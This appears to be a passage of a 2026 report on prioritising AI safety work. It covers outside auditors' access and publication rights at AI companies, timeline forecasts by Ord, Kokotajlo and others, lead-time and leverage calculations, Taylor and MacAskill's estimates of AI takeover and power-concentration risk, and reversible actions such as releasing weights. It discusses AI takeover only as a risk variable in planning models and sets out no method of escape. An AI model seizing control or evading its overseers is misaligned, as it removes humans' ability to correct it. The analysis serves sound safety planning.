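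|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk staff | Selected models, data and monitoring systems | Not announced |
| Interviews | Staff may share most information freely | OpenAI approves the staff in advance | Not announced |
| Publication | No veto, but redactions in narrow categories | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information | Not announced |

Outside evaluators' publication rights vary even within one company. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic has three levels of outside evaluator. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. METR, the only group at the highest level, may also tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified. At OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless the company formally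 confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

Independence is a harder problem. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic wants its evaluators to have no stake in the company and not to depend on it for money or operations. That excludes the most obvious conflicts of interest, but Anthropic still decides whom to admit. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of an assessor's team. Under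 the White House deadline, each company also hires its own auditor, and an auditor who hopes for a second contract has a reason to be lenient.

Standards for embedded evaluation are also missing, as OpenAI points out in response to criticism of its restrictions (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In December, with less than a month left to hire the auditors, the companies and the White House agreed that it was important to develop standards for auditing internal safety controls (Folha de Pernambuco, *EUA*, 2026).

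A shortage of skilled staff may soon limit audits of AI companies more than anything else. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security consultant Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, arguing that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Six companies now need auditors, and METR is already working at two of them. A funder who began training evaluators in 2024 would now have people to offer, whereas one who spent the same money asking companies for access might have secured it only a few months sooner.

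For a small group starting now, a model contract with strong publication rights looks more neglected than another general call for audits. If each of the six new auditors has a 30% chance of being free to publish its findings, and a good model contract would raise this to 50%, the expected gain is 6 × 0.2, or 1.2 more auditors who can publish. Most of that gain depends on finishing the draft before the companies sign, since a contract published in March could influence only renewals and later appointments.

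Enforcement remains the least developed part. The reported terms of the December agreement include no penalty for a company that misses the deadline or ignores its auditor, and no outside evaluator can impose one. Legislators would have to make audits compulsory, so a nonprofit could help most by drafting a bill that specifies who appoints the auditor, what the auditor may publish, and what happens when a company refuses to act on a serious finding.

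## Timeline forecasts and the time an action needs

An action's lead time is the time between starting it and seeing an effect. A nonprofit could draft a model contract for auditors in a few weeks, whereas a new field of research might need a decade to become useful. If transformative AI arrives within the lead time, the action usually comes too late, so anyone ranking slow actions against fast ones has to estimate how likely that is.

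### How to read a timeline forecast

In the Forethought essay, Ord describes two forecasts from spring 2026, his own and Kokotajlo's.

| | Toby Ord | Daniel Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI that could take over the world if its aims conflicted with ours, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
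| Median | 2038 | 2030 |
| 80% interval | 3 to 100 years (about 2029 to 2126) | 2027 to after 2050 |

The median is the year by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The 80% interval runs from the year by which that chance is 10% to the year by which it is 90%. The mode is the single most likely year. Kokotajlo's mode was 2028, two years before his median, and he gave only a 27% chance that the event would have happened by 2028. The mode comes before the median because the event can't happen earlier than today but could be many decades away, which stretches the distribution to the right.

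Ord also split Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential term. The forecast gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A planner who heard only "2030" would prepare for the second period and neglect the other three, which together are almost twice as likely.

The two forecasts also concern different events. Kokotajlo's depends on what AI can do, while Ord's includes a large effect on the world. AI might match the best experts some years before it doubles the rate of progress, because laboratories, factories and regulators take time to respond. Part of the eight-year gap between the medians may therefore come from the different definitions.

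Scott Alexander forecasts capability and deployment separately in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives only a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs within ten years of that point. He could reasonably give a date in the 2030s or the 2040s, depending on which stage he was asked about.

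### The forecasts in autumn 2026

Kokotajlo's median forecast has moved both earlier and later. The first four figures below come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), and the last comes from readers' comments on the AI Futures Project blog. The exact milestone he was forecasting varied a little.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median |
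|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 |
| November 2025 | About 2030 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2028 |

A larger change followed in November 2026. After studying Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had a model that gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

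All six forecasters in the group now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. That is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median for this milestone had been about 2030. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, an event close to the one in Kokotajlo's spring forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agrees with moving the forecast earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 a little below 50%.

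These numbers assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts what would happen if AI progressed as fast as is technically feasible. A planner also needs to account for the chance of a slowdown. For example, if expert-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would prevent this, the overall chance is 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%.

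Other forecasts are much later. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports an April and May survey in which a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events) gave a median of 2050. The panel was forecasting AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was February 2033 in early September. Both figures predate METR's report. Lee contrasts the panel with the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review from an investment firm, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody will be able to grade the prediction fairly.

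### Ord's case for a broad distribution

Ord argues that our forecasts should take into account that many informed people have studied the question and still disagree. Anyone who settles on a narrow range of years has to assume that they see more clearly than their peers, even though the peers are right about half the time. The experts also draw on evidence from different fields, and no one person is in a good position to weigh it all. Ord concludes that we should adopt a broad distribution, and notes that many of the experts already have one.

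The simplest way to follow this advice is to average the experts' probabilities. If one forecaster gives a 60% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and another gives 20%, a planner who trusts them equally should use 40%.

But the experts may not be equally reliable. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters had underestimated AI the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, which was higher than most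 forecasts, and it reached 94% by September.

This is good evidence for giving more weight to the forecasters who expected fast progress, even though company leaders have commercial reasons to predict it. But the effect on a broad distribution is modest. If the planner in the example trusted the first forecaster three times as much as the second, the chance by 2030 would rise from 40% to 50%, and half the probability would still fall after that year.

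Skill at predicting benchmarks may also be a poor guide to when AI will transform the world. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now. The record on benchmarks is mixed too, since Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for AI research tasks in 2025 were mostly accurate.

A second objection is that the evidence has narrowed the range since Ord wrote. In August a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts weren't converging, and Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. By November both expected a superhuman researcher in 2027. But the biggest reason for both forecasts was the same METR report, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

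According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true acceleration could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The index it used covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful to its conclusions, so outsiders can't properly check those conclusions. METR saw no major obstacle to another 12 months of progress but had little confidence in that finding.

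The November evidence justifies a much higher probability that transformative AI arrives in 2027 or 2028. It is less informative about what happens if those years pass without it, perhaps because governments intervene or automated research runs short of computing power. A sensible forecast should therefore put more probability on early dates than before, while keeping a long tail of later ones.

### The lead-time discount

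To allow for the risk of being late, multiply an action's value by the chance that it takes effect before the deadline:

**discounted value = value if in time × P(T > L)**

An action loses its value if its lead time is longer than the time until the deadline. Ord's five-year book has a one-in-five chance of being too late, so it keeps 80% of its expected value. Kokotajlo's spring median was four years away, so under his forecast a four-year project keeps only about half.

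A slow action beats a fast one of equal cost if its advantage in value is larger than its disadvantage in timing:

**value of slow action ÷ value of fast action > P(T > L of fast action) ÷ P(T > L of slow action)**

If the fast action takes effect immediately, the right-hand side is simply 1 divided by the share that the slow action keeps.

| Forecast | Slow action takes effect | Share of value kept | How many times as good it must be |
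|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, spring 2026 | In five years | 80% | 1.25 |
| Kokotajlo, spring 2026 | In four years | About 50% | 2 |
| Kokotajlo, spring 2026 | January 2033 | 37% | 2.7 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | End of 2027 | 35–65% | 1.5–2.9 |

Fast actions usually take some time too, so a slow action needs less of an advantage to match them. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of arrival within a year, so a one-year action keeps 90% of its value. The four-year project then has to be 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 times as good to match it.

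Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best option about half the time after they allow for AI timelines. He reasons that the best option is often several times better than the second best. An action three times as good as the fastest alternative would still rank above it in every row of the table.

Published rankings rarely show gaps that large. In *Expert Survey*, the top research area scored 21.25 and the fifteenth about 17. If those scores measured value, and only the top area needed five years, Ord's mild discount would reduce its score to 17 and move it to the bottom of the published list, while the discount from Kokotajlo's forecast would remove it from the list.

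The formula assumes that a late action is worthless. If a late project would still do a quarter of its intended good, the four-year project keeps 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 62.5% of its value and has to be only 1.6 times as good as an immediate one to match it. If late projects are worthless, a delay from 2030 to January 2033 cuts the share the project keeps from about 50% to 37%.

The chance that a project will finish in time also rises as time passes without expert-level AI. Under Kokotajlo's spring forecast, there was a 72% chance that expert-level AI would not have arrived by January 2029. If it hasn't arrived by then, the project's chance of finishing in time rises from 50% to about 0.50 ÷ 0.72 = 69%. A funder who pays in annual instalments can use the updated figure each year.

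### When the deadline comes before transformative AI

Many actions have to take effect well before transformative AI arrives. thezvi distinguishes the date when AI reaches a given level of ability from the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. He considers it unlikely but realistic that humanity will pass that point in 2027.

Most opportunities for influence end for more ordinary reasons, such as companies signing contracts with auditors or a bill passing. Security has to be in place before a model worth stealing exists. Lifland and colleagues warn that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. A five-year programme to protect weights would finish far too late for a model trained in 2027, even if AI took another decade to transform the economy.

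To include such a window, you multiply by the chance that it is still open. Suppose Ord's five-year book is meant to influence a law. Suppose also that there is an 80% chance that transformative AI won't have arrived by then and, if it hasn't, a 70% chance that legislators won't have settled the matter. The book keeps 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of its value, so it has to be about 1.8 times as good as an immediate action. The 70% has to apply only to futures in which transformative AI hasn't arrived by then. Legislators are more likely to act early if AI is advancing quickly, so an estimate across all futures would count some of the same bad futures twice.

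New opportunities for action can also arise later. Ord expects the range of politically acceptable AI regulation to be very different by 2035, when unemployment may have reached double digits and the public may feel strongly about AI. A proposal that no legislator would sponsor now could be useful then, if someone has kept it up to date.

The deadline for some work comes after AI becomes highly capable. Support for displaced office workers matters most when AI is replacing them, and Alexander gives only a 25% chance that this will happen within three years of AI becoming able to do their jobs. Anyone who discounts this support using a forecast of AI's abilities will probably rank it too low.

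### Work that cannot be hurried

Extra money can shorten a project only where people can work in parallel. Suppose a team in spring 2026 plans secure hardware that needs two and a half years of design, then a year and a half of manufacturing and testing. A second design team would halve the design time, so the project would finish in January 2029 instead of 2030. Under Kokotajlo's spring forecast, finishing earlier raises the share of value kept from about 50% to 72%, a relative increase of 44%, so the second team is worth hiring if it adds less than 44% to the project's cost. But more money can't bring the total below 18 months if each test has to wait for the result of the previous one.

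AI may shorten some of these steps, as it apparently has at Anthropic. It can help engineers write and check a design, but it can't make a legislature meet more often or give a new official five years of experience. As AI speeds up the rest of the work, these waits will make up a larger share of the lead time.

Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that some work has serial depth. Each step depends on the one before, so a large team that starts late can't catch up with a small one that started early. He also argued for starting early on work that sets the direction of a field, makes later work more effective or brings in more people. Research on the details of a specific risk can often wait, because people see a danger more clearly as it gets closer.

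Growth is hard to speed up because each generation of members recruits the next. In 2009, Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Seventeen years later it had more than 10,000 members. If it had grown at a steady rate from the two founders, membership would have doubled about every 17 months. It would have had only about 140 members halfway through the period, so stopping then would have forfeited nearly 99% of the final membership.

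A median date is therefore especially misleading for work that compounds. Suppose a training network doubles in size every four years, and transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in 4, 12 or 20 years. By then the network will have grown to 2, 8 or 32 times its original size, an average of 14. Someone who planned around the middle date would expect 8. But the average depends heavily on the latest date, and few networks keep doubling for 20 years.

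Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) argues that, other things being equal, people should prefer to work early and on risks that might come early. Nobody knows when a risk will arrive, extra work brings diminishing returns, and more people will probably join later. The newcomers can help if AI arrives late, but not if it arrives before they join. Ord similarly says in the Forethought essay that the present neglect of AI safety can matter more than the chance of finishing too late.

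Cotton-Barratt's argument supports early direct work on AI that might arrive soon, while Ord recommended spending the following decade, which has now passed, mainly on direction, skills and growth, and leaving more of the research on specific risks until later. A training programme that doubles its intake every two years has time for about six doublings if transformative AI arrives in 2038, but only one if it arrives in 2028.

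## What the same effort is worth in short, medium and long timelines

A project that finishes in time can still do far more good in one timeline scenario than in another. Suppose a group completes a playbook for weight theft next spring. If transformative AI arrives in 2027, it may be one of the few such documents that anyone has tested. If AI arrives in 2045, companies will probably have replaced it several times. Leverage is the expected impact of a given effort if a particular scenario comes true, including any loss from finishing late. A ranking needs the leverage of each action in each scenario, weighted by how likely the scenario is:

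**value of an action = sum over scenarios of (probability of the scenario × leverage of the action there)**

Take two invented actions of equal cost, a security drill for AI companies and a fellowship that places engineers in government:

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 50% | 30% | |
| Leverage of the drill | 10 | 2 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Leverage of the fellowship | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2.9 |

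The drill ranks first, although 2.0 of its 3.3 units come from the least likely scenario. A funder who planned only for 2035, the most likely date, would choose the fellowship. The order reverses if the chance of a 2027 arrival falls below one in six and the chances of the other two dates stay in the same proportion to each other.

In his 2015 paper on allocating work across time, Cotton-Barratt did a similar sum with estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away, and assumed that the chance of making it safe rises with the logarithm of the work done. The value of extra work on the early scenario, relative to the late one, is then the product of three ratios. The median estimates were:

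- 0.22 for the probability of the early scenario relative to the late one
- 1.5 for how relevant today's work would be in the early scenario relative to the late one
- 10 for the total work that the late scenario would receive relative to the early one.

The product is 3.3, so work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable, even though that scenario was less than a quarter as likely. Cotton-Barratt then tried a model in which work today attracts more work later. That model depends only on the probabilities and the amount of past work, and it gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the late scenario about one and a half times as valuable. He expected the truth to lie between the two models. The result varied more with the estimates than with the choice of model. In the first model, using the lowest answer for every ratio gives 0.12, and using the highest gives 153.

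### Reasons to favour short timelines

Fewer people will have worked on the problem if AI arrives soon. Suppose 100 people work on AI safety, and AI is equally likely to arrive after one year or after nine. If they split the first year evenly between the two scenarios, each receives 50 person-years. The late scenario then receives eight more years of everyone's time, for a total of 850 person-years. With logarithmic returns, another person-year is worth 17 times as much in the early scenario as in the late one.

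That calculation assumes that people can use a year's work within the year, which is true of a drill but not of most research. It also assumes that the group's effort starts out evenly split across timelines. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney suggests measuring how much of the safety community's effort already goes to each timeline. If most people are preparing for 2027, the neglected scenario could be a later one.

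Short timelines are also easier to plan for, because we know which companies, methods and political leaders would probably be involved. But those conditions may be unfavourable. Delaney notes that someone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to safety advocates may find longer timelines more politically promising.

The argument from risk is that fast progress leaves less time to respond, so an early arrival is more dangerous and there is more danger to remove. This holds only if effort can reduce the danger. In a common model, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so extra effort helps most when that chance is near 50%. An effort that raises a 50% chance of survival to 51% would raise a 5% chance to only about 5.2%, and a 95% chance to about 95.2%. Someone who puts survival at 50% in 2027 and 95% in 2045 should therefore favour the early date, while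 someone who puts it at 5% in 2027 and 50% in 2045 should favour the late one, even though both think early arrival is riskier. Delaney calls these two attitudes "firefighting" and "playing to your outs".

Finally, work for later scenarios can often wait. If 2027 passes without incident, people who prepared for it can turn to 2035, but nobody can go back and prepare for 2027. This argument is weaker for work that can't be rushed later. If a training network doubles in size every four years, starting it a year late leaves it only 16% smaller in the end, which seems acceptable in exchange for a year of urgent work. But a planner who postpones it for the same reason four years in a row will end up with a network half the size.

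### Reasons to favour longer ones

Resources can grow, because money earns returns and researchers train other researchers. The effective altruism movement, from which much of the AI safety community comes, has grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, its resources would grow two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035. But other people's resources will grow too. If total spending on the problem rose tenfold while one funder's money rose sixfold, that money would achieve only 60% as much as in the earlier scenario, again assuming logarithmic returns.

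We will also understand the problem better. Researchers have analysed some threats in depth only in the last few years, including AI-assisted coups and a gradual loss of human influence. With ten more years, they might find much better ways to prevent them. But governments and companies would have the same knowledge and might solve more of the problem without help.

Politics may change too. In an interview summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord suggested that mass unemployment could make slowing AI popular with voters. Today's safety researchers might not benefit from the change, however. Many work at or with the leading AI companies, and would have less access if a government project or a Chinese company took the lead.

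Some of the best work takes years. Ord accepts that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, and that it addresses the period when society is least prepared. But he rejects the advice that everyone should choose projects that produce results within a year or two, because a slow project that is 10 or 100 times as good is well worth the risk of finishing late. However, few people can show in advance that their slow project is even 10 times as good as the alternative.

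### Taylor and MacAskill's estimate

These arguments all concern how much we could reduce the danger. In January 2026, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill also considered how good the future would be if humanity escaped it. Their Forethought paper, *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, compares three dates for fully automated AI research and development, when AI can do all the work of improving AI.

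| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely leader | A current leading American company | Probably the United States, but possibly China | The United States or China, about equally likely |
| Progress after automation | Fast and driven mainly by software | Probably slower | Probably slower still |
| Society | Much like today | Has had a decade to adapt to AI | Has used AI throughout the economy for some time |

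An action can affect the future's expected value in two ways. Takeover impact is the reduction in the risk that AI seizes control, multiplied by the value of the future if it doesn't. Trajectory impact is the improvement in that value, multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover. Suppose there is an 80% chance of avoiding takeover, and the future would then be worth 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising the chance by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025 to the expected value. Raising the value to 0.26 adds 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.008.

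To estimate takeover impact, we therefore need to know how valuable a future without takeover would be. Taylor and MacAskill assume that most of this value depends on reaching a future close to the best possible, and that this requires humanity to avoid four kinds of failure. For each kind, they both estimated the chance of avoiding it, assuming success on the rows above.

| | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
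|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Printed total | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

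Extreme concentration means fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. Other catastrophes include wars and engineered pandemics. Values are good enough if people who hold them would arrive at the best values through careful reflection. The last row covers people who fix their values too early, ideas that corrupt those values, and groups that fail to reach bargains that benefit everyone. Taylor and MacAskill set a fifth factor, the chance of a near-best future once all this has gone well, at 1 for every date because they had no strong view on how it varies.

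MacAskill's totals are much lower than Taylor's, mainly because he is more pessimistic about values. The lower totals don't affect the choice between dates, which depends only on the ratios, and MacAskill and Taylor both rank 2035 first.

Taylor's reasoning about power shows why. For 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive lead over every other country, with a 22% risk of a coup if it does. She gives China a 10% chance of such a lead, with about a 50% risk of extreme concentration of power if it gains one. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding both outcomes. By 2045, the American coup risk falls to 7% because progress is slower and people are better prepared, but China's chance of a decisive lead rises to 50%, which cancels the improvement.

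The same expectation about China also lowers the estimates for values and, to some extent, for reflection, so the four factors are less independent than they look in the table. A reader who thinks Chinese leadership would be less harmful, or less likely, would raise several of the 2045 figures together. If Taylor had used her 2035 figures for power, values and reflection, her 2045 total would have been 0.27, the same as for 2035.

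Taylor's printed factors for 2045 multiply to 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.157, but the printed total is 0.14. If the factors are right, her estimate for 2035 is about 1.75 times her estimate for 2045, instead of the 1.93 in the note, and the order of her three dates doesn't change. MacAskill's 2045 factors give 0.042 instead of the printed 0.043, a negligible difference, and his 2027 and 2045 totals were already almost equal.

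### What the break-even figures mean

Dividing the 2035 total by the 2027 total gives 0.27 ÷ 0.21 = 1.29 for Taylor and 0.068 ÷ 0.044 = 1.54 for MacAskill. Someone trying to prevent a takeover has more leverage in the 2027 scenario only if they can reduce the risk by at least 29% more than in 2035 on Taylor's figures, or 54% more on MacAskill's. For example, a team that could cut the risk by 1 percentage point in 2035 would have to cut it by about 1.3 points in 2027 on Taylor's figures, or 1.5 on MacAskill's.

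Taylor and MacAskill deliberately leave the probability of each scenario out of these thresholds. To include it, you multiply the threshold by the probability of the 2035 scenario and divide by that of the 2027 scenario. If 2027 is twice as likely as 2035, Taylor's threshold falls from 1.29 to 0.64, so early work would be better even if it reduced the risk by a third less. If 2027 is half as likely, the threshold rises to 2.57.

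### Different advice for workers, funders and reformers

Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well clear the 29–54% threshold. If AI arrives soon, there will be more money than people able to use it, so each of those people will matter more. They advise this group to focus on short timelines.

They favour dates closer to 2035 for funders, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend usefully in a year or two. More time would let funders build organisations and train staff, and perhaps pay for large numbers of AI researchers that humans can still control. Anthropic's stock-market listing illustrates the difficulty. Its seven co-founders have pledged shares worth $112 billion at the listing price, but many employees can't sell or give away most of theirs until next spring, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises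 hopes for a charitable windfall*. That leaves these employees about nine months before the end of 2027.

For a funder who has cash now, aiming at 2035 is no reason to hold the money until then. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled the best spending schedule and tentatively concluded that funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders were actually spending no more than 3%. At 35% a year, a fund would spend nearly three quarters of its capital in three years, ignoring investment returns.

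People working on the quality of the future, for example by making coups harder or public debate better, get the opposite of the advice given to direct workers. Their efforts are wasted if AI takes over, and Taylor and MacAskill think takeover is less likely on longer timelines. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 60% on a 2027 timeline and 85% on a 2045 timeline, the same improvement to the future is worth 42% more on the later one.

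This advice is the most tentative, because Taylor and MacAskill don't know whether the same improvement would be possible in 2045. We might have better ideas by then but less influence over whoever is building AI. In the example, the advantage disappears if people could improve the future by only 70% as much in 2045 as in 2027.

The Forethought note describes several of its estimates as "illegible guesses" and says that short timelines could easily have come first if the estimates had been made on a different day. Before the exercise, both authors had expected longer timelines to have better futures. If Taylor had raised her 2027 estimates by just eight points for values and five for reflection, her 2027 total would have been 0.26, almost equal to her total for 2035. The method is more useful than the numbers, because anyone who counts only the reduction in risk is assuming, usually without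 noticing, that survival is equally valuable in every scenario.

### Two simpler ways to weight the years

Delaney weighed five reasons for longer timelines against four for shorter ones, found the case for shorter ones slightly stronger, and suggested that people should perhaps act on "30th percentile timelines". This means planning for the date by which they think there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. That date was early 2029 in Kokotajlo's spring forecast and somewhere between 2029 and 2038 in Ord's.

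The rule is easy to use and shifts plans towards early dates without ignoring the forecast, but it reduces a distribution to one year. In the drill and fellowship example, the 30th percentile falls in the 2035 scenario, so the rule picks the fellowship even though the drill has the higher expected value. Delaney acknowledges that in theory we should weigh an action's effects across all timelines. He also thinks people should specialise, with staff at AI companies concentrating on very short timelines and high-school students on long ones, even if they all believe the same forecast. One reader of the post asked for a matrix with actions as rows, timelines as columns and a rough leverage in each cell, which is what the full sum requires.

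tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, keeps the whole distribution but changes what it measures. The post argues that planners should ask when people will make the most important decisions about AI, since many of these will come before or after the technical milestones. It takes rough shares from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt and multiplies them by leverage:

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Product | Rescaled to 100% |
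|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13 | 13% |

The period with the smallest share of decisions becomes the most important one to work on. tlevin applies this to a master's degree that takes up 2027 and 2028 and makes its holder 40% more effective until the end of 2036. Without the leverage column, the degree narrowly wins, scoring 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63 against 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 for going straight to work. With leverage included, the degree still scores 63, but going straight to work scores 90.

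tlevin says the multipliers may be totally wrong, since they adapt the answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey at Coefficient Giving in 2024. The conclusion about the degree is sturdier than that sounds. Work beats study whenever leverage before 2029 is more than 1.2 times leverage in the following eight years, and the multiplier for the years after 2036 makes no difference. With a multiplier of 3, the degree would have to double its holder's effectiveness to break even.

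A more serious problem with the method is that it applies the multiplier to every decision made before 2029, whenever AI arrives, while the arguments for high leverage concern worlds in which AI arrives soon. If AI arrives in 2040, a law passed in 2028 could still be very important, but other people would have plenty of time to improve it. Using the multiplier for all early decisions therefore probably overstates the case for immediate work.

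tlevin also leaves out the value of the future after a takeover is avoided. We can combine the two approaches roughly by treating the multiplier of 3 as the extra reduction in risk that someone can achieve on a short timeline. That is well above both of the Forethought thresholds. After allowing for the better future that Taylor and MacAskill expect in 2035, early work would still be 1.9 to 2.3 times as valuable.

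### Government action in 2026

Much of the case for focusing on short timelines depends on few others having acted. In Taylor and MacAskill's 2027 scenario, the US government has made no major investment in AI safety research, and no binding international agreement covers transformative AI. The government has become noticeably more active since they wrote.

In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). On 29 September, six companies signed a one-page accord promising internal controls, a team to check them, outside evaluation and oversight by a board committee. Five days later, the president announced a federal task force that will report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. *White House says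 AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have set a December deadline for hiring auditors and January dates for control standards and board reviews.

None of this contradicts the premise as Taylor and MacAskill worded it. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The reported measures include no large budget for safety research.

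The broader assumption that hardly anyone else will be working on the problem is now weaker. Suppose official attention doubled the total effort before a 2027 arrival and left the later scenarios unchanged. With logarithmic returns, the value of further early work would halve, and tlevin's multiplier of 3 would become 1.5. That is above Taylor's threshold of 1.29 but just below MacAskill's 1.54, so the two sets of estimates would lead to opposite conclusions. Voluntary promises by six companies probably increase total effort by much less than that.

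Government attention can also make particular actions more valuable. A nonprofit with a finished draft of audit standards now has six companies that need them by January. A year ago, it would first have had to persuade those companies that they needed auditors. General appeals for the government to take AI seriously have become less valuable since then. The task force's report is due around 1 February 2027. Even if it recommends a large research programme, little money is likely to reach researchers before the end of that year, because Congress will have to fund the programme and agencies will have to hire people.

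## Reversible and irreversible actions

Anyone who waits for the federal task force's report in February 2027 will know more about what the government plans to do about AI. That could justify delaying an irreversible action, but there is less reason to delay one that its sponsor could cancel after reading the report.

### Degrees of reversibility

Few actions are completely reversible or irreversible. It helps to ask how much money and effort undoing an action would take, how long it would take and which effects would remain. The entries below are rough judgements.

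| Action | Cost of undoing | Time to undo | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a dangerous finding | Low | Minutes, for the original copy | The knowledge and all other copies |
| Releasing model weights | Low | Minutes, for the official download | Every copy that others have made |
| Passing a statute | A second majority in the legislature | Months to decades | Agencies and businesses built around the law |
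| Joining a treaty | Other countries' trust | Often three to twelve months' notice | Whatever members have already disclosed or dismantled |
| Imposing export controls | Low for the government | Days to months | Foreign factories built in response |
| Running a pilot scheme | Low | Weeks | Data already shared, and a reputation for success or failure |

Withdrawing a dangerous finding or a model's weights after release is quick but nearly useless. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them publicly. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access can cut off a customer the same day, so selling access is much easier to reverse than releasing the weights. A researcher can withhold a finding now and publish it later, but can't take it back once it's published, and can publish it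 without anyone else's agreement.

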